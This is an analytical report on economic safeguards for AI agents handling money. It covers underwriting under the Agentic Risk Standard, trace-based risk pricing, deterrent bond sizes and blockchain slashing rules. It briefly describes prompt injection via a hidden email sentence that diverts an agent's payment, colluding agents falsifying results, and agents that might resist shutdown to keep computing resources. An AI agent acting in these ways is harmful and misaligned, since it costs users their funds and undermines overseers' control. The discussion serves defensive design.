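Imamura recommends running the build and audit programs with a host that has no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud provider. The same reasoning applies to the guardrail. Jin and colleagues' prototype has such a host because it runs in Amazon's data centres, where the developer cannot reach the hardware. The bank then has to trust Amazon, whose key signs the attestation.

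The bank also has to know where the machine is, and an ordinary Intel or AMD attestation doesn't show this. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the startup software for its protected cloud machines, so somebody could run it on a suitable computer in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations do include the cloud provider's signature. Intel has published a method for any hosting company to sign for the processors it controls, but the tools for it were not yet available when the engineer wrote the post.

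For large payments, the bank could require the same check to run on machines at two unrelated cloud providers, and it could pay only if the check passes on both. A company would then have to compromise both to forge the approval.

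## Collateral before user funds are released: the Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, is meant to address losses from payments that pass every check but still go wrong. Before an agent receives a user's money, a third party can promise to cover such a loss and require the agent's side to lock a bond, called collateral in ARS.

### Who takes part

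ARS has four roles:

- The requestor wants a job done. This is a person, or an assistant agent acting for a person.
- The business agent does the job for a fee.
- The underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user for covered failures.
- The evaluator is the adjudicator, who decides whether the result meets the agreement.

A settlement layer holds the money and moves it when the required messages arrive. It can be a smart contract or ordinary payment software.

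Some jobs, such as writing a report, put only the fee at risk. For these, keeping the fee in escrow until the evaluator accepts the work is enough. In a fund-involving job, such as a currency exchange or a trade, the agent needs the user's money before anyone can see the result. Escrow cannot protect that money, because the agent can't do the job while the money is locked. ARS therefore handles the user's money separately from the fee and allows an underwriter to cover it.

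### A $10 currency exchange

Hua and colleagues follow one small job through the system:

1. Andy wants $10 changed into Canadian dollars by a deadline. His assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the business agent asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sides sign a hash of the agreement. Every later message must include this hash, so neither side can switch to different terms.
2. The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
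3. The business agent asks the underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees, for a premium of $0.20 and a bond of $1.
4. Andy pays the premium, and the business agent locks the $1.
5. Andy's side approves the release. The settlement layer checks the approvals, the amount and the destination, and sends the $10.
6. The business agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the bank's receipt.
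7. The evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.

If the exchange meets the terms, the business agent receives its fee and gets its bond back. If not, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit. The settlement layer may also slash the bond, depending on the kind of failure.

Suppose the agent loses all $10 and the policy covers the whole loss. The $1 bond pays part of it, and the underwriter pays the other $9. If such failures happen with probability *p*, the premium covers the expected payout when

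0.20 = 9*p*

so the underwriter breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.2%. At 5%, it would lose an average of $0.25 on every job. It also has running costs, so it needs a failure rate somewhat below 2.2%.

In this case, Andy loses only the $0.20 premium if the evaluator recognises the failure. The business agent loses its $1 bond and its $2 fee, but that loss would not deter an owner who planned to keep the $10.

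### The user can waive the cover

The settlement layer releases the money if

the required approvals are present AND (cover is in place OR a person has signed an override)

The cover is optional. If Andy declines to pay the premium, or the business agent refuses to lock the bond, Andy can sign a statement accepting the full risk, and the $10 goes out with no promise of reimbursement. The agreement may also allow an override when the underwriter rejects the job. Unlike a gate that always requires a proof, ARS guarantees only that each release has either cover or a person's recorded consent to go without it.

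A manipulated assistant can't sign the override, because ARS requires the person's own signature. But the assistant can tell Andy that the override is a formality. If many business agents refuse bonds, users may also start signing overrides out of habit.

When an assistant acts for Andy, releasing the funds requires approval from the assistant and from either Andy or the underwriter. Andy could therefore leave the second approval to the underwriter, but he still has to pay the premium or sign the override, so every job involving funds needs some action from a person. Chandler Fang, founder of t54 Labs, one of the companies behind ARS, wants to go further. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Fang thinks that transactions with a human in the loop get too much attention and that finance currently has no option but to pass all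 liability back to a human.

A real contract would have to solve a problem with the order of the steps. Andy pays his $0.20 before the business agent decides whether to lock its $1. If the agent refuses and Andy signs the override, he has paid for cover he doesn't get. He isn't due a refund under the rule for cancelled jobs, because this job goes ahead. The formal definition of cover also conflicts with the accompanying text. The definition requires only the underwriter's approval and the premium, so Andy would still be insured, but the text says he bears the full risk.

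ARS relies on other systems to check whether the user authorised the job. For example, the settlement layer could first check AP2 mandates, and ARS would then supply the claims procedure that AP2 lacks. Hua and colleagues also describe combining ARS with x402, a protocol for paying for online services as part of a web request. x402 can carry the transfers but has no escrow, so someone would have to build the accounts that hold fees and bonds.

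### How the simulation works

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 fund-involving jobs. The amounts vary widely, with a median of about $55 and a mean of about $112. Each business agent has its own probability of losing the whole amount, and these probabilities average 15%. At that rate, the break-even premium for Andy's exchange would be $1.35 instead of $0.20. The numbers don't come from a real market, and Hua and colleagues state that the simulation does not aim to match real-world rates.

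For a job worth *M* with an estimated failure rate *p*, the underwriter asks for a bond of

*D* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*s*(*p* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the failure rate at which the bond equals half of *M*, and *s* controls how steeply the bond rises around that point. The premium is

*p*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*)

The first part is the underwriter's expected payout. The loading *λ* is a surcharge for reserves, costs and profit.

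Users estimate the failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some error, and buy cover if their expected loss is higher than the premium. The probability that a business agent agrees to lock a bond falls linearly from 90% for a very small bond to 10% for one equal to the full amount. When an agent refuses, half of the users sign the override and half cancel.

The table applies these rules to a $10 job for which the user wants cover, with *m* = 20%, *s* = 10 and no loading.

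| Estimated failure rate | Bond | Premium | Covered | Goes ahead uninsured | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.69 | $0.73 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | $5.00 | $1.00 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | $8.81 | $0.48 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The premium is lowest for the riskiest job because the bond would pay for most of the loss. But few agents post such a large bond, so the riskiest jobs are the least likely to be insured.

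### What happened to users

In the first test, the underwriter knows every agent's true failure rate, and only the loading changes. With no loading, users buy cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss is 61% lower than in a market without underwriters. With a loading of 100%, which doubles the premium, they buy cover for 13% of jobs, and their average loss is 24% lower than in a market without underwriters.

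These percentages overstate the benefit because they leave out the premiums. With no loading, users pay as much in premiums, on average, as the underwriter pays out in claims. As a group, they gain only from the forfeited bonds and from avoiding some risky jobs. The underwriter spreads the other losses more evenly among users, which helps anyone who couldn't afford to lose $10,000 at once but doesn't reduce the total.

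The number of failures also falls, by 12 to 23% in this test, because some risky jobs don't go ahead. This result follows largely from the assumptions that agents often refuse large bonds and that half of the users then cancel. The simulation doesn't count what users lose when they cancel a job that would have succeeded. At a failure rate of 40%, the cancelled jobs would have succeeded 60% of the time.

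Another test varies how the bond rises with risk. User losses fall by 16 to 44%, and failures by up to 31%. Failures fall most when the bond starts at low risk and rises gently. The underwriter earns the most, $11,166, when the bond also rises gently but reaches half the amount only at a failure rate of 35%.

### When the underwriter ran out of money

With perfect knowledge of the failure rates and no loading, the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. Hua and colleagues conclude that a fair premium is too low to cover the largest losses. But their formula gives the underwriter an expected profit of zero, and the simulation used a single random seed, so another seed might well have produced a surplus. Their practical advice is still right, since an insurer with no margin and no reserves depends on luck to stay solvent. A loading of 10% gave a surplus of $3,419, and the highest surplus, $9,431,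 came at 60%.

Underestimating the risk did far more damage. In the most extreme case, the underwriter missed every risky transaction and raised no false alarms. It therefore estimated a failure rate of zero for every job and charged no premium. Users took this free cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt.

User losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when underwriters underestimated risk in this way. That was possible only because the simulated underwriter keeps paying claims after its money runs out. A real underwriter would stop paying, and later claimants would receive only the forfeited bonds.

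Overestimating the risk makes bonds and premiums larger, which helps keep the underwriter solvent but drives users away. With many false alarms, user losses fell by about 53%. The paper contradicts itself on deferred failures in this test, describing 19% as the highest reduction but also reporting 40 to 42% for other settings.

### The missing failure rates

An underwriter for Andy's exchange has to know whether the agent fails in 2% of jobs or in 5%, which is hard to learn from a short record. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.2% has about an 11% chance of completing 100 jobs without a failure. A new version of its model may also behave differently from the version that produced the record. Hua and colleagues say the bottleneck is estimating the risk, not moving the money.

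In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the risk from traces, the logs of what an agent did at each step. They object to charging everyone who uses the same model one price, because a model that is harmless in a test environment may be ruinous in a company's financial system. They argue that the underwriter should consider the customer, the task and the trace together.

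Their method first scores each action from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to reverse, then multiplies that score by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job the action came, and how clearly the logs would link a loss to the agent. Reading a file can't cause a loss that needs reversing, so it scores zero however uncertain the agent was.

In one of their examples, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then changes a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads, tests and checks, which score zero. The code edit scores 0.081. The database change scores

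0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The trace score *R* combines the average over all the actions, 0.070, with a figure for the most dangerous ones:

*R* = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

A standard curve turns this into an estimated failure rate:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)) = 22%

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. The premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 0.3 times the worst-case average, plus $50 for administration, for a total of $12,324. That is 42% of the amount at stake, so many customers would probably prefer to have an employee check the database change.

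The method can also require such a check, stopping the agent for review when the estimated failure rate exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to reverse. Here the database change would trigger a review, but only because the calculation uses the single worst action to represent the most dangerous ones. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues use the average of the worst fifth, which here would be two of the ten actions. With that average, 0.351, the estimated failure rate drops to 13%, and the agent could change the database without a review. Because the result is so sensitive to this technical choice, the method needs testing against real losses before anyone relies on its threshold.

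### Could an ARS underwriter use traces?

Andy pays his premium before the business agent starts work, so the underwriter would have to set the price from the traces of earlier jobs. According to Xu and colleagues, this works only for an agent with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because otherwise the earlier jobs wouldn't be comparable to the new one. An agent that only exchanges currency could qualify, but not a general-purpose assistant that exchanges money one day and edits a database the next.

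In Xu and colleagues' most impressive result, from 25,000 simulated jobs, the average pricing error was $17,700 when every customer paid the same price and $569 when the price depended on the trace. But they generated the simulated traces from the true failure rates with a little noise, so the traces were bound to be informative.

Real traces provided much less evidence. In 5,000 logs of coding agents, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same logs reached 68%. These logs tested the score only indirectly, because failing a coding task is different from causing a loss that a customer could claim.

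Traces look more useful for deciding when to stop an agent. On 1,000 real coding logs, reviewing 19% of the runs lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Blocking every dangerous type of tool meant intervening in 26% of the runs and left larger losses. Accurate premiums alone didn't change these losses, because insurance moves a loss to the insurer without preventing it.

The dollar amounts in these tests come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, since nobody has a large record of insurance claims for agents yet. An expert who audited 300 traces left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. The audit shows that the rules give plausible labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't confirm the size of the losses.

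They also tested an "ARS-style" premium. Premium income covered claims and administration in at most 4.5% of their simulated portfolios, compared with up to 79.8% for a premium with a large surcharge for extreme losses. They treat this as weaker evidence because many of the losses come from invented scenarios. The test may also be unfair to ARS. The ARS premium is low partly because the bond pays some of each loss, but the test's definition of solvency mentions only premium income. If the test ignored forfeited bonds, it charged the underwriter for losses that the business agents would have paid.

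Their point about shared failures is a stronger objection to the ARS simulation, in which every job fails independently. In practice, thousands of business agents may use the same model. If a faulty update made 1,000 agents like Andy's fail on the same day, the underwriter would owe $9,000 but have collected only $200 in premiums. Selling more policies wouldn't help, because the new customers' agents would fail on the same day too. Xu and colleagues recommend payout limits, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support for such events.

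### Harms that ARS does not price

ARS is easiest to apply to losses with a clear monetary value, such as unauthorised transfers, badly executed trades and prepaid goods that never arrive. Hua and colleagues leave other harms to future research, including false statements, bias, defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm. These harms have no agreed price, so the parties would have to find a measure that a contract could use.

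A policy may also exclude losses from prompt injection, the attack that many of the gates in earlier sections are meant to stop. Xu and colleagues recommend that insurers normally exclude these losses unless the customer followed specified checks on the agent's inputs and the contract covers the remaining risk. If a sentence hidden in an email made the business agent send the $10 to a thief, Andy might not be covered.

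### Commercial interests and use so far

The paper has authors from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University, t54 Labs and Virtuals Protocol, which has its own protocol for commerce between agents. Six weeks before the paper appeared, t54 raised $5 million, according to The Block's *Ripple, Franklin Templeton join $5 million seed round* (2026). The investors included Virtuals Ventures, whose name suggests a link to Virtuals Protocol.

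t54 sells risk checks for agent payments, and Fang has gone further in describing what it will do if a transaction goes wrong. In Crowdfund Insider's *t54’s Building The Trust Layer For Agentic Commerce*, he says "we will honour it for you". A company that sells risk scores or cover would benefit if ARS became the usual way to pay agents. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the scheme, so this matters less for the design than for the failure rates that a seller of cover might publish.

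t54 has released code for ARS on GitHub, but there is no public sign yet of an underwriter selling cover or paying a claim under it. The company does have a related product, x402-secure. HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes how it scores online services and payment addresses, so that an agent can find out whether a service is safe to pay before it pays. This resembles a credit check and does not promise to repay the user. Fang told Lichtenberg that the paper was a "first step" and that models of the risk in different uses should follow.

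Ordinary insurers don't have such models ready either. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers are exposed to agents through existing types of policy, largely without pricing that risk, and that exclusions are growing. It also warns that agents' capabilities appear to be improving faster than their reliability. The first underwriter to sell cover under ARS would have to set premiums with almost no claims history, for agents that may be taking on harder jobs every few months.

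## How large a bond must be, and whom it deters

In the ARS simulation, the bond is always smaller than the amount the agent handles. Such a bond can help pay for accidents. But an operator who plans to steal the money will compare the gain with the expected penalty, and because some thefts go unpunished, the bond usually has to be larger than the theft to deter it.

### The smallest bond that deters

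Suppose an operator locks a bond *S* and can gain *G* from misconduct on a task. The operator keeps the gain even if caught, as with an irreversible blockchain payment. The adjudicator slashes the whole bond with probability *p* after misconduct and, by mistake, with probability *f* after honest work.

If the fee is the same either way, a dishonest operator expects to gain *G* − *pS* on top of it, and an honest one expects to lose *fS*. Honesty pays at least as well when

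−*fS* ≥ *G* − *pS*, which means *S* ≥ *G* / (*p* − *f*)

With *G* = $100,000, *p* = 50% and *f* = 1%, the bond has to be at least 100,000 / 0.49, or about $204,000. An honest operator expects to lose an average of 1% of the bond, about $2,040, per task. It will accept the work only if the fee covers that loss and its other costs.

The bond grows quickly as *p* falls. The table keeps *G* at $100,000 and *f* at 1%.

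| Chance that misconduct is slashed | Smallest bond | Honest operator's expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $112,000 | $1,120 |
| 50% | $204,000 | $2,040 |
| 25% | $417,000 | $4,170 |
| 10% | $1.1 million | $11,100 |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| 2% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1% or less | No bond is large enough | – |

In the last row, honest operators lose their bonds at least as often as dishonest ones, so a larger bond only makes the work more expensive. Better detection is often a good substitute for a larger bond. Raising *p* from 10% to 25% reduces the bond by almost $700,000.

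Mistakes against honest operators affect the fee more than the bond. If *p* stays at 50% and *f* rises from 1% to 10%, the bond increases only to $250,000, but the honest operator's expected loss rises to $25,000 a task. Few customers would pay a fee that covers this loss.

The bond can be smaller if the operator must return the gain when caught. Misconduct then pays (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*, and the smallest bond is (1 − *p*)*G* / (*p* − *f*), about $102,000 in the first example. A gate can achieve this by holding the payment until the challenge window closes, if the customer can wait.

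None of these formulas includes the victim's loss. Suppose a supplier offers the operator of a company's purchasing agent $5,000 to approve a false invoice for $100,000. A bond of $10,200 is enough to make the bribe unattractive. If the operator takes the bribe anyway, the company can recover at most about a tenth of its loss from the bond.

### AgentCity: $376,000 for a $100,000 mission

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) apply this kind of calculation to an economy of agents with different owners. The agents vote on how to divide up a job, called a mission, and smart contracts record the result. Software then runs the tasks, and a panel of people decides on penalties. Every agent has a registered human owner, who bears the agent's losses. An agent that wins a task locks a bond for that task.

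The smallest bond is

*S* = *δV* / (*P* × *s*)

where *V* is the value of the mission, *δ* is the share of it that somebody could take by subverting one task, *P* is the chance of detection, and *s* is the share of the bond that the offender forfeits. So *δV* is the gain *G*, and *P* × *s* takes the place of *p*. The equation has no term for *f*, which amounts to assuming that honest work never leads to slashing.

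For a high-risk task, Ruan and Zhang set *δ* to 1, because one dishonest agent might take everything. They set *s* to 0.33. The chance of detection comes from having three agents, called executors, do the same task. They assume each honest executor has a 50% chance of noticing a subtly falsified result.

- If all three are honest, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.
- If one colludes with the cheat, two honest executors remain, and the chance is 75%.
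- If two or three collude, they control the vote, and the chance is zero.

Each executor is willing to collude with an assumed probability of 12%. All three are then honest in 68.1% of cases, and exactly one colludes in 27.9%. The overall chance of detection is

*P* = 0.681 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.75 = 0.805

For a $100,000 mission, this gives

*S* = 100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000

The bond is about $94,000 for a medium-risk task, which exposes a quarter of the mission's value, and about $28,000 for a low-risk task, which exposes 7.5%. Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling these amounts to allow for errors in the estimates, which brings the high-risk bond to $1.13 million.

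The required bond depends heavily on whether the executors make different mistakes. If all three use the same language model and always miss the same things, the chance of detection falls to 48% and the bond rises to $631,000. Using five independent executors raises the chance to 93% and lowers the bond to $324,000, but takes 1.67 times as much computation. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that no bond deters an attack that none of their checks can detect, such as some ways of manipulating how much computation a task uses.

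The 12% figure is weakly supported. It comes from a formula in which a registration deposit, worth $2.50 in the prototype, cuts the share of agents willing to collude from 90% to 12%. Ruan and Zhang say they chose these parameters without data. The detection formula also treats one objection as enough, even though the system accepts a result when two of the three executors agree. If detection required two objections, *P* would be only 41%, and the bond would be about $738,000.

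Slashing only a third of the bond is also expensive. Locking $376,000 and taking a third deters misconduct on a single task as much as locking $124,000 and taking all of it. Partial slashing leaves an offender with something to lose next time, but it requires three times as much locked capital.

Victims may also get less than these amounts, because the contract sends half of any slashed money to the system's treasury and half to an insurance pool. After a $100,000 theft, the pool would receive about $62,000.

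All these figures are calculations. The stakes in the prototype are far smaller, and Ruan and Zhang estimate that the lowest deters only thefts worth less than about ten cents. Their April 2026 paper reports no results from its main experiment, which was still in progress. That experiment will compare four forms of governance among 200 simulated agents, 15% of them adversarial, with a program playing the human adjudicators. A pilot with five agents and imitation contracts showed only that such an experiment was feasible. Ruan and Zhang leave testing the bond sizes to a later experiment.

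### What the locked capital costs

An honest operator gets its bond back, so what it pays is the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere. If *r* is the annual return and *T* the number of days, the cost is

*S* × *r* × *T* / 365

Ruan and Zhang calculate that locking up a $376,000 bond for a one-day task costs $52 at 5% a year and $103 at 10%. They estimate that running the language model costs between $0.10 and $1. If a challenge window kept the bond locked for a week, locking it up would cost about $720 at 10%.

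Mistaken slashing could easily cost more than that. With a 1% chance of wrongly losing a third of the bond, the smallest bond would rise slightly, to $381,000, and an honest operator would expect to lose about $1,260 on each task, twelve times the daily cost of capital at 10%. An operator deciding whether to join should therefore worry more about the adjudicator's error rate than about interest.

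Many small operators don't have $376,000. An operator that borrowed it at 30% a year would pay about $309 a day, three times as much as a competitor whose capital costs 10%. To work on ten such tasks at once, it would need nearly $3.8 million. Ruan and Zhang accept that high-risk work may go mainly to well-funded companies, even though the system is meant to be open to everyone.

They suggest pooling as a remedy but leave the details to future work. Small operators would pay into a shared bond and share any losses, much as people pool money to run a validator on Ethereum. If 20 operators shared the $376,000 bond equally, each would contribute about $18,800.

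Sharing the loss also weakens deterrence. A lone operator who steals $100,000 faces an expected penalty of $100,000. In the pool, the same operator pays a twentieth of that, or $5,000, and the other 19 members pay the rest. Making the thief pay first helps only a little, since the thief has contributed only $18,800. The other members therefore have a strong reason to check whom they admit and what each member's agent does. Pooling may work if they can do this well, but it requires them to do much of an underwriter's job.

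Another approach is to reduce what an agent can gain. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting an agent's contracts based on tests of robustness, such as whether it keeps to instructions and resists false claims from supposed authorities. The lowest of the agent's three main scores determines the limit, so good reasoning can't make up for breaking rules. The limit falls as the agent's certificate ages, and random audits can lower it sooner. An agent that delegates a task is liable for what the other agent does.

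With a limit of this kind, a smaller bond is enough. If the agent could take at most $10,000, the bond in the first example would fall from $204,000 to $20,400. The limit would also reduce losses from mistakes and manipulation, which a bond doesn't stop. But splitting a $100,000 payment among ten agents doesn't help if one operator controls them all.

### An agent that cashes in its reputation

The analysis so far has assumed that misconduct has no consequences beyond the task. But an operator with a good reputation also risks losing future customers, which might make a large bond unnecessary. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies when this is true. In its model, customers trust an agent with more money as its reputation grows. At any time, the agent can steal some of that money, give up its reputation and start again under a new identity.

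Two numbers describe the reputation. The score shows how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity shows how long and solid its record is. Both increase the volume *v*, the amount of money that customers entrust to the agent in each period. The other variables are:

- *φ*, the fee per dollar handled (the paper calls this *f*, which here already means mistaken slashing);
- *θ*, the share of the volume that the agent can steal;
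- *k*, the bond as a share of the volume;
- *a*, the cost per period of locking one dollar;
- *R*, the cost of starting again;
- *β*, the value today of one dollar in the next period;
- *q*, the quality of the work, which costs *c*(*q*) and improves later ratings.

Let *W* be the total value today of everything the agent can earn from a given reputation onwards. Honesty is the better choice if

*φv* − *akv* − *c*(*q*) + *βW*(next reputation) ≥ (*θ* − *k*)*v* − *R* + *βW*(new identity)

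where the agent picks the quality that makes the left side largest. The left side is the fee, minus the costs of the bond and the work, plus the value of the reputation it keeps. The right side is the stolen money minus the forfeited bond and the cost of restarting, plus the value of a fresh start. The agent forfeits the bond every time it steals and never after honest work, so in the terms used earlier, *p* is 100% and *f* is zero.

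Gatta and colleagues solve the model exactly for reputations that don't change from one period to the next, which approximates the case where they change very slowly. Quality then has no effect on later ratings, so the agent spends nothing on it. If the largest possible volume is $100,000 per period, their numerical values give a 6% fee, an agent that can steal 70%, a restart cost of $5,000, and a new identity that attracts $1,000 per period. The agent values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents.

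An agent that handles $100,000 earns $6,000 in each period, so all its future fees are worth 6,000 / 0.1 = $60,000 today. If it steals, it gets $70,000, pays $5,000 to restart, and later earns fees worth $540, for a net gain of $65,540. The agent therefore steals, because this is more than the $60,000 it would earn by staying honest.

An agent that handles $40,000 has future fees worth $24,000. Stealing would bring it $28,000 − $5,000 + $540 = $23,540, so it stays honest. Above a volume of about $44,600, theft pays more than honesty. Customers who entrust more money to the agent because of its long record of good work may push it past that volume.

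This result can reverse if the agent is patient. If it values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents, the fees on $100,000 are worth $120,000 today, more than the $70,000 it could steal. A better reputation then makes honesty more attractive.

#### What a bond changes

Suppose the less patient agent has to lock 10% of its volume as a bond, and locking money costs it 3% per period. At a volume of $100,000, the bond is $10,000 and costs $300 per period, which lowers the value of the agent's future fees to $57,000. Forfeiting the bond would lower the value of stealing to about $55,500, so honesty now pays better.

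This bond is a seventh of the theft, whereas the earlier example required a bond twice as large as the theft. It can be smaller because future fees and the cost of restarting already provide most of the deterrence, and because the model assumes that theft always leads to slashing. If only half of the thefts led to slashing and nothing else changed, the smallest sufficient bond would rise from about $7,900 to about $27,000. If fewer than about 30% did, no bond would be large enough, because each extra dollar of bond would add less to the expected penalty than it costs an honest agent. That cost is three cents per period, or 30 cents in total at today's value.

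Gatta and colleagues show a related problem: when *a* is larger than 1 − *β*, a larger bond can make theft more tempting for an agent with a high volume. A thief loses the bond once, but an honest agent pays every period to keep it locked, and those payments together are then worth more than the bond. In the case they solve exactly, a larger bond never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as the cost of locking a dollar stays below the fee per dollar. They leave open what happens when a bond is so large that locking it uses up the whole fee.

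They also find that a larger bond reduces an honest agent's incentive to do good work, or at best leaves it unchanged. Part of the extra income from a better reputation goes towards locking the larger bond, so improving the reputation is less profitable. They therefore advise setting the bond no higher than deterrence requires, and suggest paying interest on it to reduce the cost to honest agents.

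#### Abandoning an identity

Without a restart cost or a bond, the agent in the example would steal at every volume, since 70% of the volume is always more than fees worth 60% of it. Allen and colleagues list the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, gives agents identities and public ratings, but on its own doesn't show who is behind an agent.

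AgentCity requires a registration deposit, which Ruan and Zhang set at 10% of the mission's value for real use. Ten identities for a $100,000 mission would thus require $100,000 in deposits. But an agent with no unfinished missions gets its deposit back when it leaves, so an operator whose theft goes unnoticed can collect the deposit and register again.

An agent that steals is still usually better off keeping its old identity than taking a new one. Gatta and colleagues find that theft is generally profitable in fewer situations if the agent has to start again from nothing. If it can carry on under the same name, a theft lowers its score but leaves its long record in place, and customers may soon return. A marketplace should therefore make new identities costly and also make misconduct so visible that the old identity becomes useless.

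The paper contains proofs and numerical solutions but no data from real agents. It also assumes that the agent knows all these amounts and plans its whole future around them, which describes a calculating operator better than a language model.

### Who feels the loss

An operator who owns the bond has a reason to prevent accidents as well as to avoid theft. Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss in 5% of tasks, and more careful testing would reduce this to 1%. With the $204,000 bond from the first example, a failure raises the operator's expected penalty by

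(*p* − *f*) × *S* = 0.49 × $204,000 ≈ $100,000

Avoiding a failure in 4% of tasks therefore saves the operator about $4,000 a task, exactly what it saves the victims. The operator will pay for the testing whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. To get this result, the bond has to depend on the harm, *H*, instead of the gain:

*S* = *H* / (*p* − *f*)

The $10,200 bond that made the $5,000 bribe unattractive is much too small for this purpose. It makes the same testing worth only $200 a task to the operator.

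As with the $3,000 bond on the purchasing agent, this deters only the people behind the agent, because a model that misreads an invoice does so by mistake, whatever the penalty. The bond also doesn't deter an attacker who hides instructions in an email, because the attacker keeps the stolen money and somebody else loses the bond. A competitor might even attack an agent to get its operator's bond slashed.

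An operator could tell the model about the bond in its instructions. Some evidence suggests that language models take penalties into account when a game's rules include them. Ruan and Zhang cite an experiment by Dante (2025), who repeated Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources with five language-model agents. In these studies, each player gains by taking more from a common pool, but the group does best if everyone shows restraint. The agents achieved 100% of the best possible result when they could make agreements and punish each other, but conversation alone wasn't enough. People in Ostrom's original experiments achieved 37% without communication, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties.

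This result is encouraging for agents that understand the rules and are trying to do well in the game, but it provides little evidence about agents that make honest mistakes or follow an injected instruction to ignore earlier ones. The penalties were also part of the game, so the result doesn't show that a model would try to avoid losing its operator's money. AgentCity's main experiment is meant to test whether penalties become rarer over time as owners respond to them. Simulated adjudicators will impose those penalties, so the experiment won't show how real owners would react either.

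A developer can also make a penalty affect the model by using tasks that led to a slashed bond as training examples of what to avoid. This changes only later versions of the model, and its effect depends on how well the training works. Without such training, the penalty doesn't change the model.

A bond could consist of computing time instead of money, so that a misbehaving agent would have less capacity for later tasks. This seems closer to punishing the agent itself, but it would deter the agent only if its choices already depended on having that capacity later. For most purposes, computing time is another resource the operator has paid for. Forfeiting it would limit how much the agent could do afterwards, which may prevent some further harm, but it would compensate victims only if somebody could sell the time. Giving agents a stronger interest in keeping their computing resources also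 seems unwise, because it might lead them to resist being shut down.

An operator can't lose more than it has, even when it bears the full loss itself. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), an article about liability for accidents. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful or to insure against it, because they lose nothing extra when the harm exceeds their wealth.

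A bond has an advantage over suing the operator afterwards because the gate can refuse an operator that lacks the money. But that excludes many small companies, and lowering the bond to let them in brings back Shavell's problem. For very large harms, the problem affects almost all operators. With *p* and *f* as before, a possible harm of $50 million requires a bond of about $102 million. An operator with total wealth of $1 million has no more financial reason to prevent that harm than to prevent one of $490,000.

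## Who decides that a bond is forfeited

The bond calculations above represent the adjudicator by only two numbers, the chance that it slashes an operator after misconduct and the chance that it does so by mistake. Both depend on what the adjudicator has to find out. Two signatures are enough to prove some offences, while others require somebody to repeat a long computation or make a judgement on which reasonable people disagree.

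### Two signatures as proof

Ethereum's validators sign the blocks they propose and the votes (attestations) they cast on other validators' blocks. A validator can be slashed for three things: signing two blocks for the same position in the chain, two votes for the same round, or a vote that overlaps in a forbidden way with an earlier one.

Each offence can be proved by two conflicting messages signed with the same key. Anyone who has both messages can submit them, and the other validators check the signatures and the conflict without needing a witness or any knowledge of the circumstances.

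The two messages do not show why the validator signed them. An attacker might have signed them, or an operator might have started a backup machine that used the same key. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) argues that a test of intent would make the rule less reliable, because real attackers hide their motives. The penalty therefore applies to accidents too. Firms that run validators for other people have developed safeguards against double signing, and some advertise that they have never been penalized.

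Ethereum allows for accidents by penalizing a validator less when few others commit an offence at around the same time. Alston and colleagues give the first deduction as 1 ETH from a stake of 32 ETH, but an upgrade in May 2025 cut it to 1/4096 of the stake, less than 0.01 ETH. The second deduction, as a fraction of each slashed validator's stake, is roughly three times the share of all staked ETH that belongs to validators slashed in that period. If that share is 1%, each of them loses another 3% of its stake, or about 1 ETH. If it is a third, as could happen in a coordinated attack, they lose their whole stake.

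This rule would be harsh on AI agents. If a faulty update to a popular model made many agents fail together, as in the insurance example, operators whose only fault was choosing that model would lose the most.

Some offences by agents could leave the same kind of proof as double signing. For example, two signed purchases under one of AP2's single-use mandates would be strong evidence of a breach. The operator could rebut this with the receipt showing that the first purchase was rejected, so a program could decide the case after giving the operator time to respond.

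### Penalties on other networks

Alston and colleagues surveyed staked networks among the 100 largest cryptocurrencies, plus some smaller ones. Most penalties fall within narrow ranges:

| Offence | Most common penalty | Networks in that range | Highest penalty in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double signing | 4–6% of the stake | 63 of 75 | $375,600 |
| Being offline | 0.25% or less | 65 of 79 | $6,180 |

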